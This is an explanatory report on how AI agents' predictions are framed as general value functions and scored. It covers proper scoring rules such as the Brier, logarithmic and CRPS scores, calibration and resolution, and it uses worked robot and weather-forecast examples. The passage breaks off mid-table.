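# What makes an agent's prediction good, and why predictions are hard to score

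## What is an agent's prediction, and in what senses can it be good?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that receives observations, takes actions and learns from what follows. Much of what it learns can take the form of predictions. For example, suppose a robot near a wall has a camera and a finger with a contact sensor at the tip. It keeps an estimate of how likely the sensor would be to register contact if the robot extended the finger now. Suppose the estimate is 0.9, and the robot then extends its finger and touches the wall.

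The robot's prediction of 0.9 leaned the right way, since the robot did touch the wall, but that alone doesn't make it a good prediction. A robot that put the chance at 0.6 would have touched the same wall, and so would one that predicts 0.9 everywhere, even in the middle of an empty room. The prediction may also have been of no use, if the robot had no reason to approach or avoid the wall. These are separate problems, and to distinguish them we need to specify precisely what the robot is predicting.

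### From a number to a general value function

A prediction can be a single number ("the wall is twelve steps away") or a probability ("the chance of contact is 0.9"). It can also be an expected discounted sum, which is less familiar and has to be explained one part at a time.

At each time step the agent receives an observation, such as a camera image and a touch reading, and takes an action. A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation; "always extend the finger" is a policy, and so is "roll forward until something blocks the way". The cumulant is the signal whose future values the prediction adds up. For the robot it could be the touch reading, 1 on contact and 0 otherwise. The discount, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks the signal's later values relative to its earlier ones. The return is the sum that results:

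$$G_t = C_{t+1} + \gamma C_{t+2} + \gamma^2 C_{t+3} + \dots$$

Suppose the touch sensor will read 0, 0, 1 over the next three steps and 0 after that, and the discount is 0.5. The return is 0 + (0.5 × 0) + (0.25 × 1) = 0.25. One step later it is 0.5, and one step after that it is 1. The return rises while the sensor still reads 0, so a prediction that matches it has to rise before contact.

A general value function, or GVF, is the expected return of a chosen cumulant under a chosen policy and discount, where "expected" means averaged over the possible futures in proportion to their probability. The name comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn from reward. There an ordinary value function predicts future reward. Sutton, Modayil and colleagues (2011), in *Horde*, let any signal take reward's place. (Their definition also allows a separate final value at the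 moment the sum stops, which the simpler form above leaves out.)

The discount can change from step to step, and a discount of 0 ends the sum, so the other two forms of prediction are special cases of this one. Yan, Sarabi and colleagues (2026) apply this to machine maintenance in *General Value Functions for Remaining Useful Life and Failure-Mode Prediction*. To predict how long a machine will last, they count 1 for every step it keeps running and stop the sum at failure, so the expected return is the expected number of steps left. To predict whether it will fail in a particular way, they count 1 only on the step when that failure happens, and with no discounting the expected return is its probability. In the robot's touch prediction, the policy is to extend the finger, the cumulant is the touch reading, and a discount of 0 means that only the next reading counts.

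With a discount strictly between 0 and 1, the prediction depends on both how likely an event is and how soon it will come. A value of 0.25 could mean certain contact on the third step, as in the sum above, or a one-in-four chance of contact on the next step and no chance afterwards. For this reason, Yan and colleagues warn that their discounted failure predictions need not equal the probability of failure.

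### What a prediction is about, and how the agent learns it

In a 2023 article in *Adaptive Behavior*, Kearney, Koop and Pilarski separate the cumulant, policy and discount, which determine what a GVF predicts, from the settings that govern learning. The most important of these settings is the set of features, the components of the agent's internal description of its situation. A common kind of learner multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the products to get its prediction, and it learns by changing the weights. The step size sets how large each change is, and the trace decay sets how far back along the agent's recent path a correction reaches.

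Two learners can therefore give very different answers to the same question. If none of a robot's features distinguishes a wall at arm's length from a wall across the room, its touch predictions will stay poor no matter how long it practises. A large error might equally come from a badly chosen step size or too little experience near walls, so the size of the error does not reveal its cause.

An agent can get a target to learn from by waiting until the sum is complete, then comparing its prediction with the result. Yan and colleagues note that a completed return doesn't depend on the learner's current guesses, but it takes a whole run to obtain and can vary a great deal when runs are long or the event is rare. Temporal-difference learning avoids the wait. The current return equals the next cumulant plus the discounted return from the next step, so the agent can substitute its own next prediction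 for the part it has not yet seen. It corrects its current prediction towards the next cumulant plus the discounted next prediction.

Suppose three situations, A, B and C, always follow in that order, with contact straight after C and the sum ending there. Every prediction starts at 0, the discount is 0.5, and each correction closes the whole gap between prediction and target. On the first pass, only C's prediction changes, to 1, because the sensor fires only after C. On the second pass, B's prediction moves to 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. On the third, A's moves to 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which is the return worked out by hand above. Information about the wall moves back one situation per pass. The drawback is that each target is partly a guess, and early in learning it can be a bad one.

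### Knowledge as a large set of predictions

A single touch prediction gives an agent little knowledge, but researchers working on GVFs propose that an agent could hold much of its knowledge, perhaps all of it, as thousands of such predictions learned side by side. In Horde, a system that Sutton and colleagues built, each prediction has its own small learner, called a demon, and all the demons learn from one stream of experience. A robot can follow only one policy at a time, so Horde needs off-policy prediction, in which the agent learns about one way of behaving while it behaves in another. For example, a robot on its way to the kitchen can improve its estimate of the distance to a wall whenever it happens to step towards that wall.

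Sutton and colleagues tried Horde on the Critterbot, a wheeled robot with many sensors. In one experiment, they drove it repeatedly towards a wall while a demon predicted the number of steps left before its front proximity sensor passed a threshold. The demon's only features were 26 regions of that sensor's range, and its predictions were close to the returns the robot then experienced. In another experiment, a demon predicted how long the spinning robot would take to stop. It learned this on carpet, then adjusted when the experimenters suspended the robot in the air, and again when they set it on a wood floor.

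Those two tests involved one demon each, so they show that the questions are learnable but are little evidence about scale. On a larger scale, Horde reportedly ran thousands of demons in real time on laptops. In another experiment, eight demons each learned a policy for maximising a different sensor reading. They learned together from 100,000 steps of mostly random spinning. Training one alone on its own behaviour took about 25,000 steps, or about 200,000 for all eight, so sharing experience cut the total roughly in half. White carried this further in *Developing a Predictive Approach to Knowledge*, a 2015 doctoral thesis supervised by Sutton. White treats knowing a lot as making and updating many predictions about many courses of action, and demonstrated thousands of predictions being learned in real time on a robot.

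The robot with the finger comes from Ring (2021), *Representing Knowledge as Predictions (and State as Knowledge)*, most of which dates from about 2013. Ring starts with the touch prediction and builds others on it. The first is a prediction of what the touch prediction would be if the robot turned 30 degrees to the left, so the robot can predict touch on its left although no sensor points that way. Repeating this step produces twelve predictions arranged around the robot like the numbers on a clock. The robot then learns to turn until there is something to touch, and it predicts whether doing so would succeed, which gives an estimate of whether anything is adjacent. Counting the forward rolls until that estimate becomes high gives a rough sense of distance. Ring continues through twelve layers, up to walls, doorways, rooms and floor plans, and every prediction ultimately depends on one sensor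 that reads 0 or 1.

Ring's construction is a thought experiment that assumes a perfect learner and has Ring choose every prediction by hand. Ring acknowledges that how an agent should choose its own predictions remains unsolved. The construction supports a decent case that predictions can express spatial knowledge. Ring's wider hypothesis, that all knowledge works this way, is much bolder. It holds that "my keys are in my pocket" is simply the prediction that a hand put into the pocket would find them. Whether even an accurate prediction amounts to knowledge is a separate question.

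The programme attracts people mostly because the agent can check what it knows. Sutton had argued in *Self Verification, The Key to AI* (2001) that an AI can build up and look after only as much knowledge as it is able to check on its own. A database may contain the statement that birds have wings, but people have to find its mistakes, so it can grow only as large as people can monitor. Ring gives the example of Cyc, a huge knowledge base written by hand, which once asked visitors to a website to confirm that most canes are heavier than most bed pillows. The robot can check its touch prediction without human labels, by extending its finger and comparing what it senses with what it predicted.

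The comparison is easy for touch but quickly gets harder. An agent can test a prediction only to the extent that it behaves as the prediction describes, and a robot with thousands of predictions about hundreds of policies will mostly not be following the policy that any given prediction is about. Sutton (2001) conceded in a companion note that "there is a book on the table" is short to write down but very complex to verify, even in part. Sutton and colleagues define the accuracy of a demon's knowledge as its closeness to the true value function, but add that in practice one can rarely measure the gap exactly. They also say little about how the agent should use its knowledge, and call their comments on this "only suggestive".

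Despite these difficulties, Sutton has since founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continually and do their own evaluation, according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents* (2026).

### Three senses of "good"

The meteorologist Allan Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, distinguished three ways a weather forecast can be good. Consistency is the match between a forecast and the forecaster's own judgement. Quality is the match between forecasts and what happens. Value is the benefit people gain by using forecasts to make decisions. "Usefulness" is a better word for Murphy's value here, because "value function" already means an expected return. For an agent, usefulness can include improvements in further learning as well as in decisions.

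Although consistency seems to matter little for a lone robot, which acts on the same number it computes, it matters when somebody rewards forecasts by their scores. A forecaster who privately puts the chance of rain at 60 per cent may announce 90 if the scoring formula rewards boldness. Proper scoring rules are designed to remove that incentive. Outsiders usually cannot check consistency, because they cannot see the judgement behind the forecast. Brooks and Doswell (1996), who compared forecasts with observations, wrote that they could say nothing about it.

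Quality is what most people mean by accuracy, and it is what nearly all evaluations measure. Measuring it requires a record of outcomes. One touch can't show whether a robot that predicted 0.9 was more accurate than one that predicted 0.6, but a few hundred touches in varied places might. If the prediction is of a discounted sum under a policy the robot seldom follows, the robot may never observe the outcome.

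A prediction's usefulness can differ from its quality. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a specialist group under the World Meteorological Organization, gives the example of forecasting clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which is a high-quality forecast with little value. It also describes a model that predicts isolated thunderstorms in the right region but the wrong spots. That forecast would score poorly on most standard measures, but a meteorologist preparing a public warning might find it very useful. Similarly, a robot's prediction of no contact in the middle of an empty hall is accurate but useless. If the robot predicts a return of 0.5 when the true return is 0.25, the prediction places the wall one step too close but may still get the robot to brake in time.

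Murphy thought forecasts become useful only by influencing decisions. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, quote him as saying that "Forecasts possess no intrinsic value." Murphy also reports that the relationship between quality and usefulness is nonlinear, and that higher quality may even reduce usefulness unless quality is treated as having several dimensions. Someone who reduces quality to a single error figure could therefore pick the forecast with the smaller error and be worse off. Kearney and colleagues set out to show that this can happen to an agent, using a touch prediction in the video game Minecraft.

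## Which scores reward an honest probability?

You can't tell from a single touch how accurate a robot's probability was, so people usually judge many predictions together. They apply a scoring rule, a formula that turns a prediction and its outcome into a number, and average the scores. In this report, a lower score is better, although some authors flip the sign.

Brier (1950), of the US Weather Bureau, explained in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* how a badly chosen scoring formula can tempt forecasters to misstate their beliefs. Forecasters can often work out how different forecasts would affect their verification score more easily than they can work out the weather, and they may then forecast something other than what they expect.

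A proper scoring rule removes that temptation. Suppose a predictor believes that an event has probability q and reports p. Its expected score, S(p, q), is the average of its scores under the two outcomes, weighted by q and 1 − q. The rule is proper if no report has a lower expected score than the honest one, p = q. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, write this condition as S(q, q) ≤ S(p, q). The rule is strictly proper if every report other than q has a higher expected score.

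### The Brier score

The Brier score is the squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome, (p − y)², where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. With probability q the predictor scores (1 − p)², and with probability 1 − q it scores p². Its expected score is therefore

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = q - 2pq + p^2 = q(1-q) + (p-q)^2$$

The expected penalty for an honest report is q(1 − q), which the predictor can't change. Reporting p instead of q adds (p − q)² to that penalty. This term is zero for an honest report and positive for any other, so the Brier score is strictly proper. If a robot believes that its chance of touching a wall is 0.7, the honest report has an expected penalty of 0.21. Reporting 0.9 raises it to 0.25, and reporting 1 raises it to 0.30.

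A small lie raises the average penalty only slightly. Reporting 0.8 instead of an honest 0.7 adds 0.01 on average, while the penalty for an honest 0.7 is either 0.09 or 0.49, depending on how a single touch turns out. The score does reward honesty, but it would take many predictions to see this in the results.

Brier's original formula adds the squared error for "rain" to the squared error for "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2 and gives double the figure above. He applied it to ten forecasts of rain, on three of which it rained, and they scored 0.19. Saying 30 per cent every time would have scored 0.42, and saying 20 per cent every time would have scored 0.44. Forecasting "no rain" with certainty every time would have been right seven times out of ten and scored 0.60.

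### Rules that favour a false report

Absolute error, the distance between p and y, is improper, even though it seems like a natural alternative to squared error. If the robot believes 0.7 and reports 0.7, its expected absolute error is (0.7 × 0.3) + (0.3 × 0.7) = 0.42. If it reports 1, its error is 0 when it touches the wall and 1 when it doesn't, so its expected error falls to 0.30 and it does better by claiming to be certain.

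The same thing happens with beliefs other than 0.7. For a belief q and a report p, the expected absolute error is q + p(1 − 2q). This is a straight line in p, so its lowest point is at p = 0 or p = 1. The best report is 1 for a belief above one half and 0 for a belief below one half. *Proper scoring rules for prediction assessment* (Lindgren, 2026) gives the general reason, that expected absolute error is smallest at the median. When an outcome is 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise, its median is 1.

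A reward can have the same flaw. *Scoring Rules*, a chapter by Zhang and Ding in an online forecasting course, considers a rule for forecasting snow. A forecaster who reports a probability p of snow gets p points if it snows and 1 − p if it doesn't. Someone who believes the chance of snow is 60 per cent expects 0.52 points for reporting 60 per cent and 0.60 for reporting 100 per cent.

The same arithmetic applies to a learning algorithm. If it adjusts its probabilities to reduce absolute error, it will move them from 0.7 towards 1. If it uses a strictly proper score instead, its probabilities will tend towards the true ones, given enough data and a model that can represent them. Waghmare and Ziegel treat this as a second reason to use proper scores, alongside their use in judging forecasts.

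Another popular measure is the percentage of correct yes/no calls, where any probability of at least 0.5 counts as "yes" and anything lower as "no". A robot that believes 0.7 expects to be wrong 30 per cent of the time whether it reports 0.51, 0.7 or 1. The measure is proper because no false report has a better expected score than the honest one, but it is not strictly proper because many false reports have the same expected score. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) classify it this way in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, under the name "zero-one score". The measure discards most of the information in a probability. Zhang and Ding compare someone who correctly says 60 per cent for a series of events with someone who says 100 per cent for all of them. Both get the same score because all their forecasts count as "yes".

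Meteorologists often report a skill score, which compares a forecaster's score with that of a reference forecast such as the long-run frequency of rain. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. Suppose that, for a single forecast, the reference gives a 20 per cent chance of rain and the forecaster believes the chance is 50 per cent. The reference's Brier score is 0.64 if it rains and 0.04 if it stays dry. The skill score divides the forecaster's score by the reference's, so an error on a dry day counts sixteen times as much as the same error on a wet day, and the forecaster maximises the expected skill score by reporting about 6 per cent. Murphy showed in 1973 that the gain from such hedging becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows, so this is mostly a problem for short records.

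### The logarithmic score and the continuous ranked probability score

The logarithmic score is minus the logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to what actually happened. For a yes/no event it is

$$-y\log p - (1-y)\log(1-p)$$

Under the logarithmic score, where lower is better, a robot that believes an outcome has probability 0.7 expects to score 0.61 if it reports 0.7 and 0.76 if it reports 0.9, using natural logarithms. If it reports 1, its expected score is infinite, because it gave zero probability to an outcome it considers possible. In machine learning, this score is called log loss. According to Waghmare and Ziegel, the public forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score, and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score.

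Zhang and Ding, who credit Eric Neyman with the idea, show how both scores come out of the same requirement. Let L(x) be the penalty when the predictor gave probability x to what happened. The expected penalty is q L(p) + (1 − q) L(1 − p). If it is to be lowest at p = q, its slope must be zero there, which means that

$$q\,L'(q) = (1-q)\,L'(1-q)$$

Infinitely many choices of the slope L′ make the two sides equal. If L′(x) = −1/x, both sides are −1, and L(x) is −log x, the logarithmic score. If L′(x) = −2(1 − x), both sides are −2q(1 − q), and L(x) is (1 − x)², the Brier score.

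Both scores extend to events with several possible outcomes. The logarithmic score then depends only on the probability the predictor assigned to the outcome that occurred, not on how the predictor divided the rest. Waghmare and Ziegel cite a 1979 proof by Bernardo that no other differentiable proper score has this property, apart from rescaled versions of the same formula.

That becomes awkward when the outcome is a quantity. Suppose a wall is four steps away. A robot that was sure it was five steps away did better than one that was sure it was fifty, but both gave zero probability to four, so both have an infinite logarithmic score. The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, takes distance into account. The predictor reports a cumulative distribution F, where F(x) is the probability that the quantity is at most x, and scores

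$$\text{CRPS}(F, y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big(F(x) - \mathbf{1}\{y \le x\}\big)^2\,dx$$

The term 1{y ≤ x} is 1 if the outcome y is at most x and 0 otherwise. So for each threshold x, the expression inside the integral is the Brier score of the prediction "the wall is within x steps", and the CRPS adds up these scores over all thresholds.

Suppose the robot gives a probability of one half to two steps and one half to four, and the wall is four steps away. At every threshold between two and four, the robot gave a probability of 0.5 to the false claim that the wall is closer than the threshold, so its penalty is 0.25. These thresholds span two steps, so the CRPS is 0.5. A robot certain of two steps would have a penalty of 1 at each of those thresholds, for a CRPS of 2.

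That second figure is the distance between the prediction and the wall. As Gneiting and Raftery note, the CRPS reduces to absolute error when a predictor puts all its probability on one number. Absolute error failed as a score for probabilities, but the CRPS lets a predictor report its whole distribution, and the honest distribution has the best expected score. When the outcome can only be 0 or 1, the CRPS is the Brier score.

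### Where proper scores come from

The expected Brier score had two parts, the cost of an honest report and an extra cost for departing from it. Every proper score divides in the same way. The expected score of an honest report is the score's entropy, and the excess is its divergence:

$$S(p, q) = \underbrace{H(q)}_{\text{entropy}} + \underbrace{d(p, q)}_{\text{divergence}}$$

*Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) lists the two parts for several common scores. In the table below, F is the distribution the predictor reports and G is the one it believes.

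| Score | Entropy | Divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Brier | q(1 − q) | (p − q)² |
| Logarithmic | −q log q − (1 − q) log(1 − q) | q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)) |
| CRPS | ∫ G(x)(1 − G(x)) dx | ∫ (F(x) − G(x))² dx |

For the logarithmic score, these are Shannon's entropy and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, both standard quantities in information theory.

More surprisingly, the entropy determines the score. A scoring rule is proper exactly when it comes from a concave entropy function, meaning one whose graph never bends upwards, and it is strictly proper exactly when the graph has no straight stretches. According to Waghmare and Ziegel, John McCarthy characterised proper scores for finitely many outcomes in 1956. Savage developed the idea in 1971, and Gneiting and Raftery proved it for outcomes of any kind, under the mild condition that scores are finite except where a predictor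 gave zero probability to something that happened.

For a yes/no event it is easy to see why this works. Draw the entropy H as a curve over the beliefs from 0 to 1. When a predictor reports p, give it the straight line that touches the curve at p. The height of the line at the right-hand end is its score if the event happens, and the height at the left-hand end is its score if it doesn't:

$$S(p,1) = H(p) + (1-p)H'(p), \qquad S(p,0) = H(p) - pH'(p)$$

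If the predictor's real belief is q, its expected score is the height of that line above q. A tangent to a concave curve lies on or above the curve everywhere, so the expected score can't fall below H(q), and the predictor reaches H(q) by reporting q. The gap between the line and the curve at q is the divergence. Putting H(p) = p(1 − p) into the two formulas gives (1 − p)² and p², which is the Brier score again.

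Conversely, any proper scoring rule makes an honest predictor's expected score concave in q. Under any scoring rule, the expected score of a fixed report is a straight line in q. If the rule is proper, the honest report has the lowest expected score at each q, and the minimum of a set of straight lines is concave.

The picture explains both failures above. For yes/no calls, the entropy is the smaller of q and 1 − q, so its graph is a tent with two straight sides. A line along one side touches the curve at every belief from 0.5 to 1, so all those reports tie. For absolute error, an honest predictor expects 2q(1 − q). This curve is concave, but the lines for the reports cut through it instead of touching it. At a belief of 0.7, the curve is at 0.42, and the line for a report of 1 passes beneath it at 0.30.

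### Why squared error suits expected returns

A general value function predicts an expected return, which is a mean and usually isn't a probability. Squared error works here for much the same reason as before. If the agent predicts v and the return turns out to be G, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(v-G)^2\big] = \text{Var}(G) + \big(v-\mathbb{E}[G]\big)^2$$

Lindgren derives this by writing the error as the gap between the return G and its mean plus the gap between the mean and the prediction. When this sum is squared, the cross term averages to zero because the return's deviations from its mean average to zero. That leaves the variance of the return, which doesn't depend on the prediction, and the squared gap between the mean and the prediction, so the best prediction is the mean. The Brier formula is the case in which G can only be 0 or 1, since the mean of such an outcome is the probability that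 it equals 1.

Absolute error can favor a very different prediction from squared error. Suppose a robot rolls forward with a discount of 0.5. In two runs out of five it makes contact on the third step, for a return of 0.25, and in the other three it never makes contact. The expected return is 0.1. Predicting 0.1 gives an average squared error of 0.015, while predicting 0 gives 0.025. But the average absolute error is 0.12 for predicting 0.1 and only 0.10 for predicting 0. An engineer who ranked these two predictions by absolute error would therefore choose 0, which is the correct return only when the robot never makes contact.

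Neither measure is wrong in itself. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009) argues that anyone who wants a single-number forecast should either announce the score in advance or say which summary they want, such as the mean or a quantile. Squared error is one of the Bregman functions, which are exactly the measures under which reporting the mean gives the best expected score. Each Bregman function measures the gap between a convex curve and one of its tangent lines.

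Squared error leaves out how spread out the returns are. The best prediction is 0.1 whether the return is always 0.1 or is 0.25 in two runs out of five and 0 in the rest. An agent could also be asked to state a variance, but Lindgren shows that adding this variance to the squared error as a penalty doesn't encourage honesty, because the agent can always lower the sum by claiming a variance of zero. The Dawid–Sebastiani score instead divides the squared error by the stated variance and then adds the logarithm of that variance. This score is lowest on average when both the stated mean and variance are right.

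### Calibration, resolution and uncertainty

An average Brier score of 0.2 doesn't reveal whether the predictor was overconfident, poorly informed or facing a hard problem. To separate these, sort the predictions into groups that share the same probability. Let group k contain n<sub>k</sub> predictions of p<sub>k</sub>, and let o<sub>k</sub> be the fraction of them in which the event happened. The algebra from before, with the observed frequency in place of the belief, gives the group an average score of (p<sub>k</sub> − o<sub>k</sub>)² + o<sub>k</sub>(1 − o<sub>k</sub>). Averaging over all N predictions, and writing ō for the overall frequency of the event, gives

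$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k(p_k-o_k)^2}_{\text{calibration error}} - \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k(o_k-\bar{o})^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\bar{o}(1-\bar{o})}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

Calibration error measures how far the stated probabilities are from the observed frequencies. Resolution measures how well the predictor separates likely cases from unlikely ones, and it is subtracted because more of it improves the score. Uncertainty depends only on the outcomes, so it is the same for everyone who answers the same questions. Bröcker proved that every strictly proper score splits into these three terms, with the score's own divergence and entropy in place of the squares.

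A cardinals' conclave makes a good example, which comes from Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*. There are 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope, and for each cardinal there is a question asking whether he will be elected. One forecaster gives every cardinal 1 per cent. Another gives 10 per cent to each of five front-runners and half a per cent to each of the other 95, and one of the front-runners wins. (The second set of probabilities adds up to only 97.5 per cent, but correcting this would barely change the score.)

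The first forecaster is perfectly calibrated, since exactly 1 per cent of the 1-per-cent predictions came true. The second is not. One in five of the front-runners was elected, which is 20 per cent against a forecast of 10, and none of the others was. Even so, the second forecaster has the better Brier score:

| Forecaster | Calibration error | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
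| 1 per cent for everyone | 0 | 0 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |
| Five front-runners | 0.0005 | 0.0019 | 0.0099 | 0.0085 |

Most of the resolution comes from the five front-runners. They make up 5 per cent of the questions and their observed frequency is 0.19 above the overall rate, so they contribute 0.05 × 0.19² ≈ 0.0018. The gain is almost four times the calibration error. The percentage of correct calls would not distinguish the two forecasters, because both put every cardinal below one half and so both get 99 calls out of 100 right.

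Paleka and colleagues use the example to show that calibration can penalise useful forecasting. It does on this one set of questions, but the second forecaster may still be well calibrated. With five front-runners and one conclave, the observed frequency among them can only be 0 or 20 per cent, so a forecast of 10 per cent cannot match it. Over many conclaves in which one of the five front-runners won half the time, 10 per cent for each would be exactly right.

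The better score also depended on a front-runner winning. Had one of the other 95 won, the second forecaster would have scored 0.0104, which is worse than the score for giving everyone 1 per cent. If one of the five front-runners wins half the time, the second forecaster averages about 0.0095 and still does better. If the five are chosen at random, they include the winner only one time in twenty, and the average rises to about 0.0103. Bolder probabilities therefore improve the Brier score on average only if they reflect some information, and a single conclave is far too little evidence to show that they do.

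*A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) points out that the split is useful only when several predictions share the same probability. If they are all different, every group contains one prediction and its observed frequency is 0 or 1. Resolution then cancels uncertainty exactly, and the "calibration error" is the whole score. Evaluators usually put similar probabilities into the same bin, but the result then depends on where they draw the boundaries.

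### An honest report can still be uninformed

Under a strictly proper score, a predictor gets its best expected score only by reporting the probability it believes, as long as the report doesn't influence the outcome. This guarantee doesn't extend to a contest in which only first place counts, because it concerns the expected score rather than the chance of winning. The expectation is calculated from the predictor's own beliefs, which may be inaccurate.

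*Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) gives an example that can be adapted to the robot. Suppose half the places in a building are near a wall, where extending the finger produces contact 90 per cent of the time, and half are in the open, where it does so 10 per cent of the time. A robot whose features can't distinguish the two kinds of place should predict contact with probability 0.5 everywhere. This prediction is honest and perfectly calibrated, and its expected Brier score is 0.25. A robot that can distinguish them predicts 0.9 near a wall and 0.1 in the open, and its expected score is 0.09. The difference of 0.16 is due to the missing information. A robot with those features can't reduce the remaining 0.09, but a better sensor might.

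Proper scores at least rank these two robots correctly. Bröcker proved that if one forecaster's predictions contain all the information in another's, the first has at least as much resolution. If both are also well calibrated, the first scores at least as well. Without calibration this isn't guaranteed, because overconfidence can outweigh the benefit of a forecaster's extra information.

Overconfidence is the easier of the two faults to repair. Brier tabulated 85 forecasts of rain and found that it rained only half the time when forecasters gave a probability of 80 per cent or more, and 7 per cent of the time when they gave one below 20 per cent. The forecasters could tell wet days from dry ones but overstated the chance of rain, and Brier suggested that they adjust their scale. A similar adjustment would not help the robot that always says 0.5. Its number is already correct on average, and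 any formula that converts 0.5 into another number would give the same result whether the robot is beside a wall or in the open.

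## Why can two proper scores rank the same predictors differently?

Under every strictly proper score, predicting the true probability gives the best expected score. But predictors rarely know the true probability, and two proper scores can rank imperfect predictors differently. Patton (2020) showed in *Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts* that these differences can persist even with unlimited data, so they aren't only due to small samples.

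Suppose a delivery robot tips over on 1 per cent of the trips it makes at full speed, and nothing it senses beforehand distinguishes those trips from the others. Predictor A always puts the chance of tipping over at 0.0001, and predictor B always puts it at 0.05. Their expected scores are:

| Prediction | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| A: 0.0001 | 0.0100 | 0.092 |
| B: 0.05 | 0.0115 | 0.081 |
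| The truth: 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.056 |

A beats B on the Brier score but loses on the logarithmic score. The Brier score depends on the difference between the predicted and true probabilities, and A is only 0.0099 too low while B is 0.04 too high. The logarithmic score depends more on their ratio, and A's probability is a hundred times too small while B's is five times too large. Collecting more trips would only bring the average scores closer to the figures in the table.

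### Scores as mixtures of decisions

Which of the two predictors is better depends on how people use the predictions. Meteorologists study this with the cost-loss model, which Palmer and Richardson explain. A user can pay C for protection against an event that would otherwise cause a loss L. If the event has probability p, an unprotected user expects to lose pL, so protection is worth buying when p is greater than C/L. This ratio is the user's threshold.

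Suppose driving slowly prevents the robot from tipping over but costs its owner 1 unit per trip. If the robot is carrying glass and a fall would cost 500, the threshold is 1/500 = 0.002. The true risk is 0.01, so the robot should drive slowly. An owner who trusts B makes it do so and pays 1 per trip, but an owner who trusts A lets it drive at full speed and loses 5 per trip on average. If the robot is carrying pillows and a fall would cost only 25, the threshold is 0.04 and the robot should drive at full speed. The owner who trusts A then loses 0.25 per trip on average, while the owner who trusts B still pays 1 per trip to have it drive slowly.

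More generally, A misleads every user whose threshold is between 0.0001 and 0.01, and B misleads every user whose threshold is between 0.01 and 0.05. Both predictions lead everyone else to the same choice as the truth would.

Schervish (1989), in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors*, connected these decisions to proper scores. For a yes/no event, a proper score is a weighted sum of the losses of users with different thresholds. Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist’s Guide to Epistemic Utility*, gives a version that takes only a few steps. Count only the losses that a user with perfect foresight would have avoided, and set L to 1, so that a user with threshold t pays t for protection. If the event happens and the user is unprotected, the avoidable loss is 1 − t, because even perfect foresight would have meant paying t. If the user buys protection and nothing happens, the avoidable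 loss is t. A prediction of p leads users with thresholds below p to buy protection and the rest to go without. If m(t) is the weight on users with threshold t, the total losses are

$$S(p,1)=\int_p^1 (1-t)\,m(t)\,dt, \qquad S(p,0)=\int_0^p t\,m(t)\,dt$$

where the first formula applies if the event happens and the second if it doesn't. Setting m(t) = 2 for every threshold gives (1 − p)² and p², the Brier score. Setting m(t) = 1/(t(1 − t)) gives −log p and −log(1 − p), the logarithmic score. Levinstein also considers the spherical score, which divides the probability given to what happened by √(p² + (1 − p)²) and subtracts the result from 1. Its weights are largest near one half.

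| User's threshold | Brier weight | Logarithmic weight | Spherical weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2 | 1,001 | 1.0 |
| 0.03 | 2 | 34 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 2.8 |

The two scores rank A and B differently because they weight thresholds differently. B misleads users across a wider range of thresholds than A does, so B does worse when all thresholds have equal weight. A's narrower range lies at very low thresholds, which the logarithmic score weights so heavily that A does worse.

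It also explains why the true probability gets the best expected score under every proper score, since it misleads no user. Some pairs of predictors keep the same order whichever proper score is used. For example, a predictor that always gives 0.03 misleads only users whom B also misleads, so it beats B under every strictly proper score.

The model still works when protection is imperfect. In Levinstein's example, carrying an umbrella leaves the user worse off by 2 on a dry day and better off by 3 on a wet one, so the threshold is 2/(2 + 3) = 0.4. The model assumes that neither the prediction nor the user's choice affects whether the event happens, which is reasonable for rain.

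### Predictors that know different things

Anyone who knew the true frequency could correct both A and B by replacing their numbers with 0.01. But two proper scores can also rank predictors differently when each predictor makes the best possible use of what it knows.

Patton gives three conditions that together ensure proper scores rank two predictors the same way. Both predictors' models must have the right form, neither model may contain errors from estimating its parameters on limited data, and one predictor must have all the information the other has. If any of these conditions fails, the ranking may depend on the score. A simulation in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026) shows the scores agreeing when the conditions hold. Three of its forecasters made ideal use of different amounts of information, and both the CRPS and the logarithmic score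 ranked those with more information higher. Two others had as much information as the best of the three but used it incorrectly, and both scores ranked them below that forecaster. An improper score ranked one of those two, PessimisticPenny, first.

Two predictors often know different things. Paleka and colleagues imagine a test with 50 questions about events that happen half the time and 50 about events that happen 5 per cent of the time. The first forecaster has perfect foresight about the rare events but knows nothing useful about the others, so it gives each of the others 50 per cent. Its Brier score is 0 on the rare events and 0.25 on the rest, for an average of 0.125. The second forecaster gives every rare event 5 per cent, which scores 0.0475, but knows enough about the other events to score 0.15 on them. Its average is about 0.10, which is better.

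The logarithmic score almost reverses this ranking. A calibrated forecaster could score 0.15 on the even-odds questions by giving probabilities of about 82 or 18 per cent. The average logarithmic scores would then be 0.347 for the forecaster who foresees rare events and 0.338 for the other one. If the second forecaster were slightly less well informed and gave 80 or 20 per cent, the ranking would depend on the score:

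| Forecaster | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
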